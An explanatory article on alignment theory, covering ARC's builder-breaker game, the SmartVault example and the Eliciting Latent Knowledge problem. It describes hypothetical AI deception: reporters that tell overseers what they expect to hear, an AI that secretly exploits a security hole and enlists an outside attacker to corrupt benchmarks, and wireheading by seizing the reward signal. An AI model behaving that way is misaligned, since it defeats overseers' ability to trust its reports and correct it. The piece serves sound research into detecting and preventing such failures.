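# Ruling out AI alignment methods by counterexample

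## Alignment proposals and the builder-breaker game

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to do what its developers intend. An alignment proposal describes a way of building or training an AI so that it does. Researchers have written many proposals, ranging from a paragraph to pages of pseudocode, and much of the theoretical work in the field consists of finding out on paper where they fail. One person proposes a method, and then someone else, or the same person, looks for a counterexample, which is a situation that fits all the method's assumptions but in which the method still gives a bad result. If one is found, the proposer repairs the method or gives it up and tries another.

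The fullest account of how to do this is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment. It presents the practice as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", played on one imaginary example, a vault containing a diamond.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

Testing many alignment proposals on today's AI systems would reveal little about whether they work, because the failure that worries people would appear only in more capable systems. Christiano and colleagues fear that a strategy that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. For example, a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could pass every test for years, then fail quite suddenly as the systems become superhuman in the areas that matter.

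Another obstacle is that people often cannot check the result. Developers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers have no such loop, because they want to know whether a model will take harmful actions once it is in use and cannot safely use a dangerous model to find out. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as the model's score on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. In most sciences later work exposes bad judgements of that kind, but in alignment they might come to light only after someone has released the system.

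Even the proxies are getting harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that in 43% of audit transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked some choice it made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test.

Christiano and colleagues think that by working on paper they can examine many training strategies in the time it would take to implement one, and they can also reason about AI systems that nobody can build yet. But a verdict reached this way rests on argument alone, so it depends heavily on the rules for reaching it.

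### The rules of the game

The builder proposes a method and the breaker describes a case in which it fails. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The breaker fills in only the details that bear on the outcome.
3. The builder describes the behaviour that they hope training would produce in that world.
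4. The breaker describes a bad behaviour that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may reply that the scenario is implausible. Usually this means asking the breaker for more detail, and then either finding an inconsistency or arguing that training would produce the desired behaviour after all.

If the reply succeeds, the breaker has to find a new test case. If it fails, the builder has to find a new strategy, though in practice the builder often gets to revise step 3 first, using ideas from the bad behaviour the breaker described. The breaker's test case has to be plausible but need not be likely, and many people dispute this standard.

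Most rounds stay informal. The builder tends to start with a loose idea that could become any number of training strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. The builder fills in details only when the breaker has trouble doing this, and those details give the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this looseness to that of a mathematician's informal proof, which is acceptable as long as either side could be more precise on request. If every attempt to make a vague counterexample precise failed, they would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

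Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, thinks of the game as cooperative, though the names suggest a contest, and to an extent as the ordinary method of philosophy. Both players want a plan that works. Roughly, the breaker guards against accepting a bad plan and the builder against rejecting a good one. On this view, a helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible, and leaves fiddly technical objections for plans that have survived the broader ones.

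Christiano and colleagues hoped that the game would end in one of two ways. They might find a method that appears to work on paper and is therefore ready to test in practice. Or they might find a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that the problem should have a solution. Neither outcome would be a proof, because both depend on what a particular group of people managed to think of. A method that looked good on paper would also still need all the work of making it succeed in practice.

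### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI operates them.

The core of that AI is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate how good each outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted video should get a high rating.

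Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, which is why the AI is needed. Some keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera. In the simplest version, from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, so the predicted video looks perfect even though the diamond is gone. Nothing in the rating procedure distinguishes this plan from a real success, so a search for good-looking videos may well find it, even if no thief has thought of it.

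Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra cameras or other sensors, though they have nothing against installing them. A capable enough system might find plans that defeat them all, and it seems dangerous to depend on adding more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Researchers would rather use what the predictor already contains. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of a camera watching a diamond, and the screen later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip must have represented the screen in its calculation. In that loose sense it "knows" about the tampering, although the predicted video may look normal for a long time. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. If the raters could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and get an honest "no",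 they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

The reporter is the part of the model that answers such questions. It is a second output attached to the same network, so it can use all the computation the predictor does to work out what is going on, but training it is difficult.

### The first round: train on easy questions

People can supply reliable answers for easy cases, but not for the cases that matter most, because in those they cannot tell what happened. In the baseline strategy, which Christiano and colleagues present as the thing anyone would try first, a weak AI operates the vault, so that a person watching can follow everything it does. It may attempt tampering, but only of an obvious sort. People answer questions about these episodes, and developers train the reporter on the answers, hoping it will keep answering honestly when the episodes get harder.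 This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already worked out the situation, and putting that into words looks like the most natural way to answer a question about it.

The breaker now needs a test case that specifies how the predictor works internally and how the people who answer the questions reason. In the report, both use a Bayes net, a network of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which depend on which. The nodes have probabilities attached, so fixing the values of some yields probabilities for the rest. The two nets have different nodes. A person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there.

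In this world, the builder wants a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's conclusions into the person's terms. To say where the diamond is, it searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and checks which of the person's options covers that spot. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, the translator says so, even if the video looks reassuring.

The breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, infers what a person would conclude from seeing them, and gives that as its answer. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has computed.

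| What happens in the vault | What a person watching would believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | It is there | "There" | "There" |
| A clumsy theft in plain view | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A theft behind a flawless fake image | It is there | "Gone" | "There" |

The training data contain no episodes of the flawless kind, because the weak AI cannot produce them. For an episode *x*, *t*(*x*) is the true answer and *h*(*x*) is the answer a person would give. Training compares the reporter's output with *h*(*x*), since people wrote the labels. The direct translator outputs *t*(*x*), assuming the predictor has the facts right, and the human simulator outputs *h*(*x*). If people make no mistakes in the training episodes, the two outputs are equal there and both reporters get a perfect score, so the data do not favor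 either. If people make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

The builder can still reply that real neural networks are messy and that no one expects a trained predictor to be one large, tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues grant this but keep the counterexample. The test case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and a realistic predictor would probably do something like inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time. They also think it would be odd for a strategy that works on messy predictors to fail on a simple one.

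The breaker's counterexample must also show a clear-cut failure. The model has to understand the question and know the right answer, yet give an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete. A predictor that forecasts a convincing picture of a diamond *because* the plan swaps in a fake meets these conditions. This rules out the baseline, so the builder has to propose something else.

The breaker's argument shows only that good performance in training on easy questions does not rule out a human simulator. It does not show that such training would produce one, or even that it probably would, though it is easy to misread that way. Demski warns about the same misreading elsewhere in alignment research, where outsiders mistake a breaker's "what if" for a confident prediction.

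*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. It models the situation with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what causes what, what the AI can observe and what training rewards. The human simulator becomes an "evaluation simulator", since whatever checks the answers need not be a person. The paper's example is a model trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict, which is wrong when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to see.

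Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every agent that performs optimally across all changes in its environment is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator. Like the informal version, this second theorem doesn't give the probability of this happening. It also covers only training that depends on how the agent behaves, so it doesn't apply to a method that looks inside the network or otherwise favours honest reporters over equally capable agents. And it assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address an AI whose concepts have no simple translation into human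 ones, a problem that came to dominate the later rounds of the game.

The distinction between the two reporters is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which describes a way to train language models under many different qualities of oversight, uses this distinction to explain the problem it addresses.

### After the list runs out

The 2021 report considers a series of further strategies, and Christiano and colleagues conclude that none of them works in the worst case. They were still hopeful, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard. ARC has since turned to using a model's internals to estimate how likely it is to do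 something catastrophic. One of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes parts of that plan as half-baked and says nobody has yet managed to state another, optional part as a well-defined conjecture.

Christiano and colleagues expected failed rounds to be useful even if no one found a solution. People who know where the best strategies could break know what to measure and watch for, and a strategy that fails in some far-fetched case may do well enough in the cases that arise. Demski goes further and counts it as slow progress when a breaker who only suspects that a whole plan is doomed refutes its versions one at a time. A commenter on Demski's essay disagreed, arguing that the game encourages researchers to treat one speculative danger after another as settled, until they are considering only a small, convoluted set of the possible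 solutions. The commenter thought an experiment might have shown that the simple method they discarded at the start was fine.

Part of this disagreement is about how many proposals there are. Ruling out nine is useful if there are only ten, but much less useful if there is no end to them. Nobody knows how many possible ways there are to train an AI, so it is unclear how much researchers gain by ruling out every proposal they have listed.

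## What counts as a counterexample

How much researchers learn from ruling out a proposal depends on what they require of a counterexample. If a possible failure were enough, they would rule out every proposal, because any method could somehow fail and lead to something bad. If they had to show that a failure would probably happen, they could rule out few proposals on paper, because nobody can predict in that much detail what a neural network will learn. Researchers use a standard somewhere between these extremes, but they disagree about where to set it.

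### A story that stands until someone refutes it

Christiano's procedure, which predates the ELK report, alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The story has to end in "egregious misalignment", meaning that the AI strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. A proposal can also lose by being uncompetitive, meaning that the resulting AI costs far more or works far worse than one trained without regard to alignment. Without this second condition, a builder could win by proposing an AI too weak to do any harm.

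Christiano treats a story of how a method could fail as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. The way to check is to add detail. Suppose developers train an AI on people's ratings of predicted videos, as in the SmartVault, and the story is that the AI secretly gains influence and uses it to fake the footage. It might fool people by changing some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. This might raise its score if its task was to design a computing cluster and the attacker could corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Any of these details might contradict another, or something people know about the world. Christiano found no contradiction here and dropped the method, though he thought this kind of failure was likely eventually but far from certain.

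Another of Christiano's stories did turn out to be impossible. Its target was imitative generalization, a proposal to search for a model of the data that people can understand, instead of the incomprehensible one that ordinary training would find. In the story, the best model simulates the world atom by atom and reads the video off the simulation. People who adopted it could predict the video, but the model would contain nothing about how atoms relate to things they care about, because adding those facts would make it more complicated without improving its predictions. However, the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail, which is impossible. A realistic model has to treat some of the world in a rough, high-level way, but it could still do so in terms that are alien to people, which brings back the same difficulty. Finding a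 contradiction in one version of a story therefore doesn't save a proposal if a slightly different version avoids it.

A theorist who wants to show that an algorithm is slow can specify a bad input completely, for example by listing every point and connection in a graph, but a story about how an alignment method fails always leaves out some details of the world. A reader who summarised the counterexample method for a newsletter could not see how to decide when a story had enough detail, and offered one that seemed to work against any alignment method. In that story, the designers of a training method fail to consider some circumstance, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails when the neglected one arises.

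Christiano replied that this is roughly where stories start. The breaker still has to explain which features of the rule and the circumstance lead to disaster, and what sort of model training produced. The breaker then has to try to refute the story by showing that some other model would score better in training or be easier to learn. Christiano asks for more detail a limited number of times before accepting that a story is plausible enough, and agreed that this takes discretion. The reader still doubted that they could reproduce Christiano's judgements. Two careful people counting failed proposals could follow the same procedure and end up with different lists.

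Whether a story counts as a counterexample also depends on what the players assume about the world. If every algorithm looks doomed and no new ideas come, Christiano may add an assumption that would make alignment possible and discard any stories that violate it. A counterexample therefore describes a situation and a trained model that fit all the players' agreed assumptions. Training could plausibly produce that model, and the result is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.

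### Wrong answers that the model knows are wrong

For ELK, Christiano and colleagues count a failure as a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows better. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case raised to clarify the wording. The answer is unambiguously wrong only if the situation is a central example rather than a borderline one. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years has done so. The best sign that the model knows better is that it correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while denying that the event happened.

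The last condition is the hardest to pin down. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list features that together make a strong case for it. Suppose the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room when it is not. The breaker's case is strong if:

- the diamond's presence has observable effects that people roughly understand;
- the model's predictions would have to be quite different if the diamond were still there;
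- some feature of the model's internal computation reliably tracks whether the diamond is there, and the model predicts better because of that feature;
- in the episode at issue, that same feature makes the model's prediction more accurate than it would be if the diamond really were in the room.

A builder could accept all this and still argue that the model didn't really know. Christiano and colleagues would count a proposal that failed only in such debatable cases as significant progress, because every proposal they have considered so far fails in cases where the model obviously has the knowledge. Counting only clear-cut counterexamples avoids arguments about the nature of knowledge, but a proposal could survive all of them and still fail in debatable cases.

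### Possible, plausible and likely failures

These conditions limit what kind of failure counts, but they don't specify how likely it has to be. A commenter on Christiano's account of the procedure listed five standards a researcher might apply to an alignment scheme.

| Standard | The researcher is satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive | they can tell a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case | they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
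| Worst-case | they have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible |
| Security mindset | they can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely true |

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first standard and the better ones at the second, and placed Christiano at the third. How strict the third standard is depends on what counts as "plausible". If almost anything does, the standard becomes ordinary paranoia, and if very little does, it comes close to the typical-case standard.

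Christiano didn't think the worst-case standard was very different from ordinary paranoia, and saw no need for a firm line between them. Christiano thought it was fine if the most plausible failure anyone can find gets less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously absurd. Christiano described the security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process. After searching for a while without finding a story of how a method fails, researchers can ask why there don't seem to be any and try to argue that there can't be. The further they go, the more Christiano expected experiments to replace this kind of theory.

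An unclear standard for what counts as a counterexample does little harm to someone deciding what to work on next. It is more of a problem for someone reviewing a list of failed proposals, because a proposal appears there as broken whether its counterexample was a far-fetched story or a near-certain flaw.

The last two names in the table come from *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. The dialogue uses them a little differently. Ordinary paranoia is imagining attacks and blocking each one, while the security mindset is removing the assumptions that an attack could exploit. For example, a programmer worried about thieves reading a file of passwords might encrypt it. But the computer then has to store the key somewhere, and a thief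 might get that too. A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that lets the computer check a password but not recover it, so that the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski thinks the builder should aim for a safety argument that states its assumptions, makes as few as possible, and uses only highly plausible ones, because each is a way for the plan to fail. The breaker can attack the argument by describing a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or a case in which all the assumptions hold and things still go badly. The second attack exposes a hole in the argument even if the case is very unlikely. The builder can fill the hole by assuming that such cases don't arise, but then has to defend that assumption.

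### The case for assuming the worst

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues defended the worst-case standard mainly on the grounds that a method might work for years and then fail suddenly as systems became more capable. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2015 in *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in alignment. In some of the failures he had in mind, the AI forms no bad intention until it reaches a certain level of ability, so even developers who could read its thoughts would see nothing wrong beforehand and would have to foresee the problem by reasoning. An objection on the same page is that researchers often haven't modelled these problems explicitly. For example, nobody had described a level of capability at which a poor understanding of self-referential reasoning would lead to catastrophe, which makes it hard to say what the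 problem is or whether it is critical. The builder-breaker game partly answers this objection because it requires the breaker to describe a case.

But even if methods can fail suddenly, an unlikely failure isn't necessarily a reason to reject a proposal. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often fail to distinguish between different reasons for assuming the worst. One reason is that something is searching for the failure. In an example from MIRI's dialogue, a program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a chance of about one in 10²³⁰⁰ of doing so. Trying random inputs would never find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might.

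Training adjusts a network to score well and, unlike an attacker of this kind, has no tendency to favor models because they are dangerous. Shlegeris writes that if half the models that training might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous models are, which can't be determined by showing that one exists. Shlegeris had been mixing up these two situations, and wrote the essay after noticing the mistake.

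Both occur in the SmartVault. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos look good, so it may well find one that fools the camera even if such plans are extremely rare. Training the reporter involves no search for dishonest reporters, and the existence of a human simulator is little evidence of how often training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues can accept this, because they assume the worst for the sake of generality. A strategy that works however the model thinks will also work in milder cases. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits with the distinction, would separate when to expect things to go badly from when to concentrate on worlds where they do. The generality argument bears only on the second question.

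The second reason for the standard is that clear warnings might come too late to act on. Christiano and colleagues describe two hopes that optimists about alignment seem to hold. One is that models will turn out to answer honestly even when they are far more capable than people, so the counterexamples never come up. The other is that developers can get by with weaker AI systems, trained on work that people can check, and that those systems can help solve alignment before anyone needs to build stronger ones. A counterexample on paper doesn't refute either hope. The risk of late warnings is a reason to start early, but Christiano doesn't want to leave everything to theory. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. Experiments might also reveal problems nobody had thought of, or facts that make alignment easier.

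The third reason is that thinking of one way a method could fail is often faster than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use very simple imaginary models because the method is supposed to work for those too. Christiano answered the usual objection, that real networks are nothing like these models, by saying that no known alignment scheme depends on a network being complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to have *some* part with a given desirable property, such as being easy to understand, but less likely to have it in *every* part.

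A harder objection appears in the comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, where one commenter argued that worst-case assumptions usually make machine-learning problems impossible. Let *f*(*θ*, *x*) be how well a method *θ* does in situation *x*. A method's worst result can't be better than its average result:

min*ₓ* *f*(*θ*, *x*) ≤ E*ₓ*[*f*(*θ*, *x*)]

So any method that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but the reverse isn't always true. The worst case can be simpler to analyse because only one situation matters, but it is harder to do acceptably well in it. The commenter cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible patterns in the data. If the world can follow any pattern, no method can guarantee good predictions.

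Another commenter answered that it depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in every world, but people can sometimes guarantee that a method won't do much worse than the best of a set of alternatives. It might be similarly sensible to ask that a robot not deliberately kill you, even in the worst case, though it remains to be seen whether this is feasible. Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. The first commenter expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and thought that many assumptions based on experiments would hold all the way to artificial general intelligence. If the first commenter is right, breakers will defeat every proposal, including any that would have worked.

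### Turner's objection and Demski's replies

Demski's main example of a breaker's argument is wireheading, in which an AI trained by reward takes control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. Demski says the point is only that reward can't rule this out, though outsiders may take it for a confident prediction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so it never sees evidence against the hypothesis that its goal is to maximise whatever number the reward circuit puts out. One proposed remedy is to let people rate hypothetical situations as well, including one in which the AI has tampered with the signal. The breaker can reply that the AI might then manipulate the raters.

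If the breaker were predicting that the AI will wirehead, a builder could design a plan that works only if it does. Demski considers that plan about as doomed as one that works only if the AI doesn't wirehead, because the breaker would then ask, "What if the agent doesn't wirehead?"

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked in reply whether the two failures were really equally probable. Turner was the commenter who complained that the game leads researchers to pile up speculative dangers until only a few contorted solutions are left, and that they could lose touch with the real problem that way. As an example, Turner described an AI that first learns by predicting data and imitating people. Developers then reward it for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Turner conjectured that the network would by then have learned about training processes in general but would not be modelling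 its own in detail. If the first rewards strengthened its concept of a diamond, it would start getting rewards by pursuing diamonds, and little would remain to push it towards valuing the reward process itself.

Turner allowed that this argument might be wrong. But a breaker's "what if it models the feedback?" tends to make people conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when they could ask which training conditions make that outcome more or less likely. Developers who had to choose a scheme tomorrow should add up the current probabilities, but those with time to learn more shouldn't abandon a simple method over a doubt they could reduce. Turner suggested an experiment in which researchers take a network trained by imitation, find the concepts that drive its decisions, and watch which of them reinforcement learning strengthens.

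Demski thought Turner might have missed that the builder is allowed to answer the breaker with an argument like the one about the diamond. Researchers can also return to an idea they had set aside if the alternatives go badly. If they treat every counterexample as a knockdown argument, they are playing the game poorly. Turner partly accepted this, and said the complaint was about the game as Turner remembered people playing it, not about an ideal version.

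Demski also pointed out that the game doesn't require worst-case reasoning. A builder can argue that a plan will probably work, and the breaker then has to describe a failure that is likely enough to matter. Suppose the plan fails only if every coin in a set comes up tails. With ten coins the chance is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with billions of coins the chance is negligible. The breaker can also point out that one unlikely failure suggests many others like it. If there were a hundred independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

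This answers Turner only if researchers play the probabilistic version. Under Christiano and colleagues' rules for ELK, the builder can show that a case is incoherent or that training would not lead to it, but can't dismiss it just because it is unlikely. So Turner's complaint still applies to the ELK version, unless researchers remember that a proposal they have ruled out might work well in practice.

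Demski agreed that if the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. But Demski admitted to a bias against relying on such tests, because it's hard to infer from them what will happen under conditions that haven't been tested. For example, a large enough network might, by chance, contain the beginnings of a system that pursues reward for its own sake, alongside the beginnings of the intended one. Training would then have to favour the intended one, and tests on a small network might not reveal the problem.

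Turner expected training to favour the intended system, because early learning builds on simple features and these steer what the network learns later. Demski said that a simplicity measure that reliably filtered out models of the training process would basically solve the problem, but that nobody had found one. The simplest program that fits a large amount of data about our universe might well be a model of the universe, including the training process. Turner answered that the argument about large networks would count against any way of scoring a network in training, even a hypothetical perfect one. Turner conceded that this didn't make the argument less credible, but didn't think Demski accepted the implication.

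## Training strategies for honest answers and the counterexamples to them

Demski and Turner argued about whether training would favour one kind of network over another that scores just as well. The SmartVault's builder faces the same question, because the direct translator and the human simulator both get perfect scores on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues first looked for training data on which the human simulator would give wrong answers. When none of their ideas worked in every case, they turned to regularizers, penalties that make training prefer one kind of solution over others that fit the data equally well.

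### Three attempts at better data

One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

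The breaker's new reporter uses the same concepts as people but reasons with them more thoroughly, so it checks all hundred weaknesses and finds the ninth. It doesn't need perfect inference, which would take far too much computation. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video, it must have identified the weakness, and a reporter reasoning as well as it can with human concepts could identify it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator would also be wrong. The operator's labels therefore never give the direct translator an advantage. The bad reporter fails only later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that no human concept covers, such as a way to corrupt memory through a property of transistors that nobody understands.

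The builder can then try improving people's concepts. AI assistants could run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results, and developers might keep the assistants safe by training them only on tasks that break down into pieces people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume that all this works and that the assistants are honest. Their counterexample is that gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score, might acquire some kinds of knowledge at a much lower cost than anything resembling science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost far less to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Since a solution can cost only a little more than training without regard to alignment, the money could run out before people understand everything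 the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then bases its answers on the best concepts people could have acquired on that budget.

A builder could reopen this round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but Christiano and colleagues didn't see how to show this. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it would also help to show that simulating people with this much assistance is too slow or too complicated, and that the extra difficulty matters for predicting the training labels.

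If gradient descent learns better than people do, people could use it to improve their own model of the world. Here, imitative generalization, which Christiano criticized with the story of the atom-by-atom simulation, means searching for the change to that model that lets people predict the videos best, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. The hope is that they would learn new facts about transistors and keep their ideas of diamonds and robbers. But, as in that story, the model that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Or it might keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

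### Ontology mismatch

This last failure is an ontology mismatch, in which a model and people use different concepts with no simple translation between them. In the easiest case to picture, an AI represents the world as atoms while people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues consider this case useful for illustration but unlikely, and think translation might be comparatively easy there. An AI could also use broader concepts than ours, for example by predicting society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither more basic nor more general than human ones, and may not even be recognisable as concepts. They point out that large language models already did many computations that researchers couldn't interpret.

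A mismatch doesn't make translation impossible. If aliens simulating our universe gave us the code, we might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to tables and people, even if discovering the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. But a worst-case solution needs a procedure for recognising the right correspondence for any model, and nobody had one. Without it, a search for a reporter that fits the labels may find the human simulator again.

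Christiano and colleagues also don't claim that ontology mismatch is the whole problem. For instance, the predictor might train smaller models or search for plans, and those models or plans might contain knowledge that a reporter for the predictor would miss. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, but they thought it had to be solved first, and the rounds that follow all assume a mismatch.

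In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a contest for new methods, the Alignment Research Center suspects that better data can't solve the problem alone, and that training probably has to take account of a model's structure as well as its answers. The theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved about error-free training labels supports this view. They also show that being honest and giving true answers are equivalent for sufficiently capable and well-informed agents, so correct labels do reward honesty, though they don't reward only honesty.

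Researchers still propose data strategies. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests telling a language model during training how good the oversight is, then relying on its latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator once the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea years earlier, which was to train a model on labels from evaluators numbered by quality, then ask it to answer as an evaluator with a higher number than any in the data. It objected that the model may just learn how people produced the labels for each number, and behave badly when given a number that this process could never have produced.

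### How a regularizer chooses

Let *L*(*r*) be the loss of a reporter *r* on the training questions, meaning how badly it answers them, and let *R*(*r*) be the penalty. Training minimises

*L*(*r*) + *λR*(*r*),

where *λ* is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, and training prefers whichever has the smaller penalty. Mistakes give the human simulator a lower loss, and the translator then wins only if

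*λ*(*R*(simulator) − *R*(translator)) > *L*(translator) − *L*(simulator).

Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties. They mostly ignore mistakes in the training data, because a penalty that favours the translator on perfect data would also leave room for a few errors. For instance, if a reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn to translate, it can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

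### Complexity

A human simulator must contain a complete model of how people understand the world and a way of reasoning with it. A direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. The translator sounds simpler, so a penalty on complexity might select it. The pseudocode penalizes the sum of the reporter's squared parameters, but Christiano and colleagues leave the details open because they expect essentially every version to fail in the same way.

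The breaker can defeat this strategy by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same size, because people's model of the world hasn't changed, but the direct translator may need more detail to find human concepts among so many nodes. For illustration, the human simulator might take 1,000,000 bits to describe regardless of the predictor's size, while the direct translator might take 10 bits per node in the predictor.

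| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter the penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Either |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Human simulator |

Above 100,000 nodes the penalty selects the wrong reporter. The builder can raise this threshold by training a separate reporter for each kind of question. A translator that only has to locate diamonds needs very few concepts, whereas a human simulator needs its full model of people to answer even one question well. If the translator then needed only 1 bit per node, the threshold would rise to 1,000,000 nodes, but a larger predictor would still exceed it. The threshold could also be higher for messy predictors. Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works on tidy predictors with up to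 10⁹ parameters and on realistic ones with up to 10¹², because most of a realistic network's parameters don't belong to any single model of the world.

The counterexample depends on the translator's size having no limit. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that uses ever lower levels of physics, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, so that a translator counting the people in a room must work through more and more levels. They admit that this isn't very realistic and can't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complicated for existing networks.

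### A worked example in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues check that the argument holds when made precise by setting it in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules are the physics of the example's world. People can't see individual cells, only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid.

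The predictor has learned the rules. It forecasts future counts using only the possible histories of the whole grid that match the counts observed so far. People don't know about cells and think in terms of a short list of objects. One has size 5 and moves diagonally, another has size 13 and moves straight at twice the speed, and a third flickers between sizes 6 and 8. People also use two vague categories, "active" and "stable", for anything confusing, and have rules of thumb, such as one that says active regions turn into a certain still object on 5% of steps.

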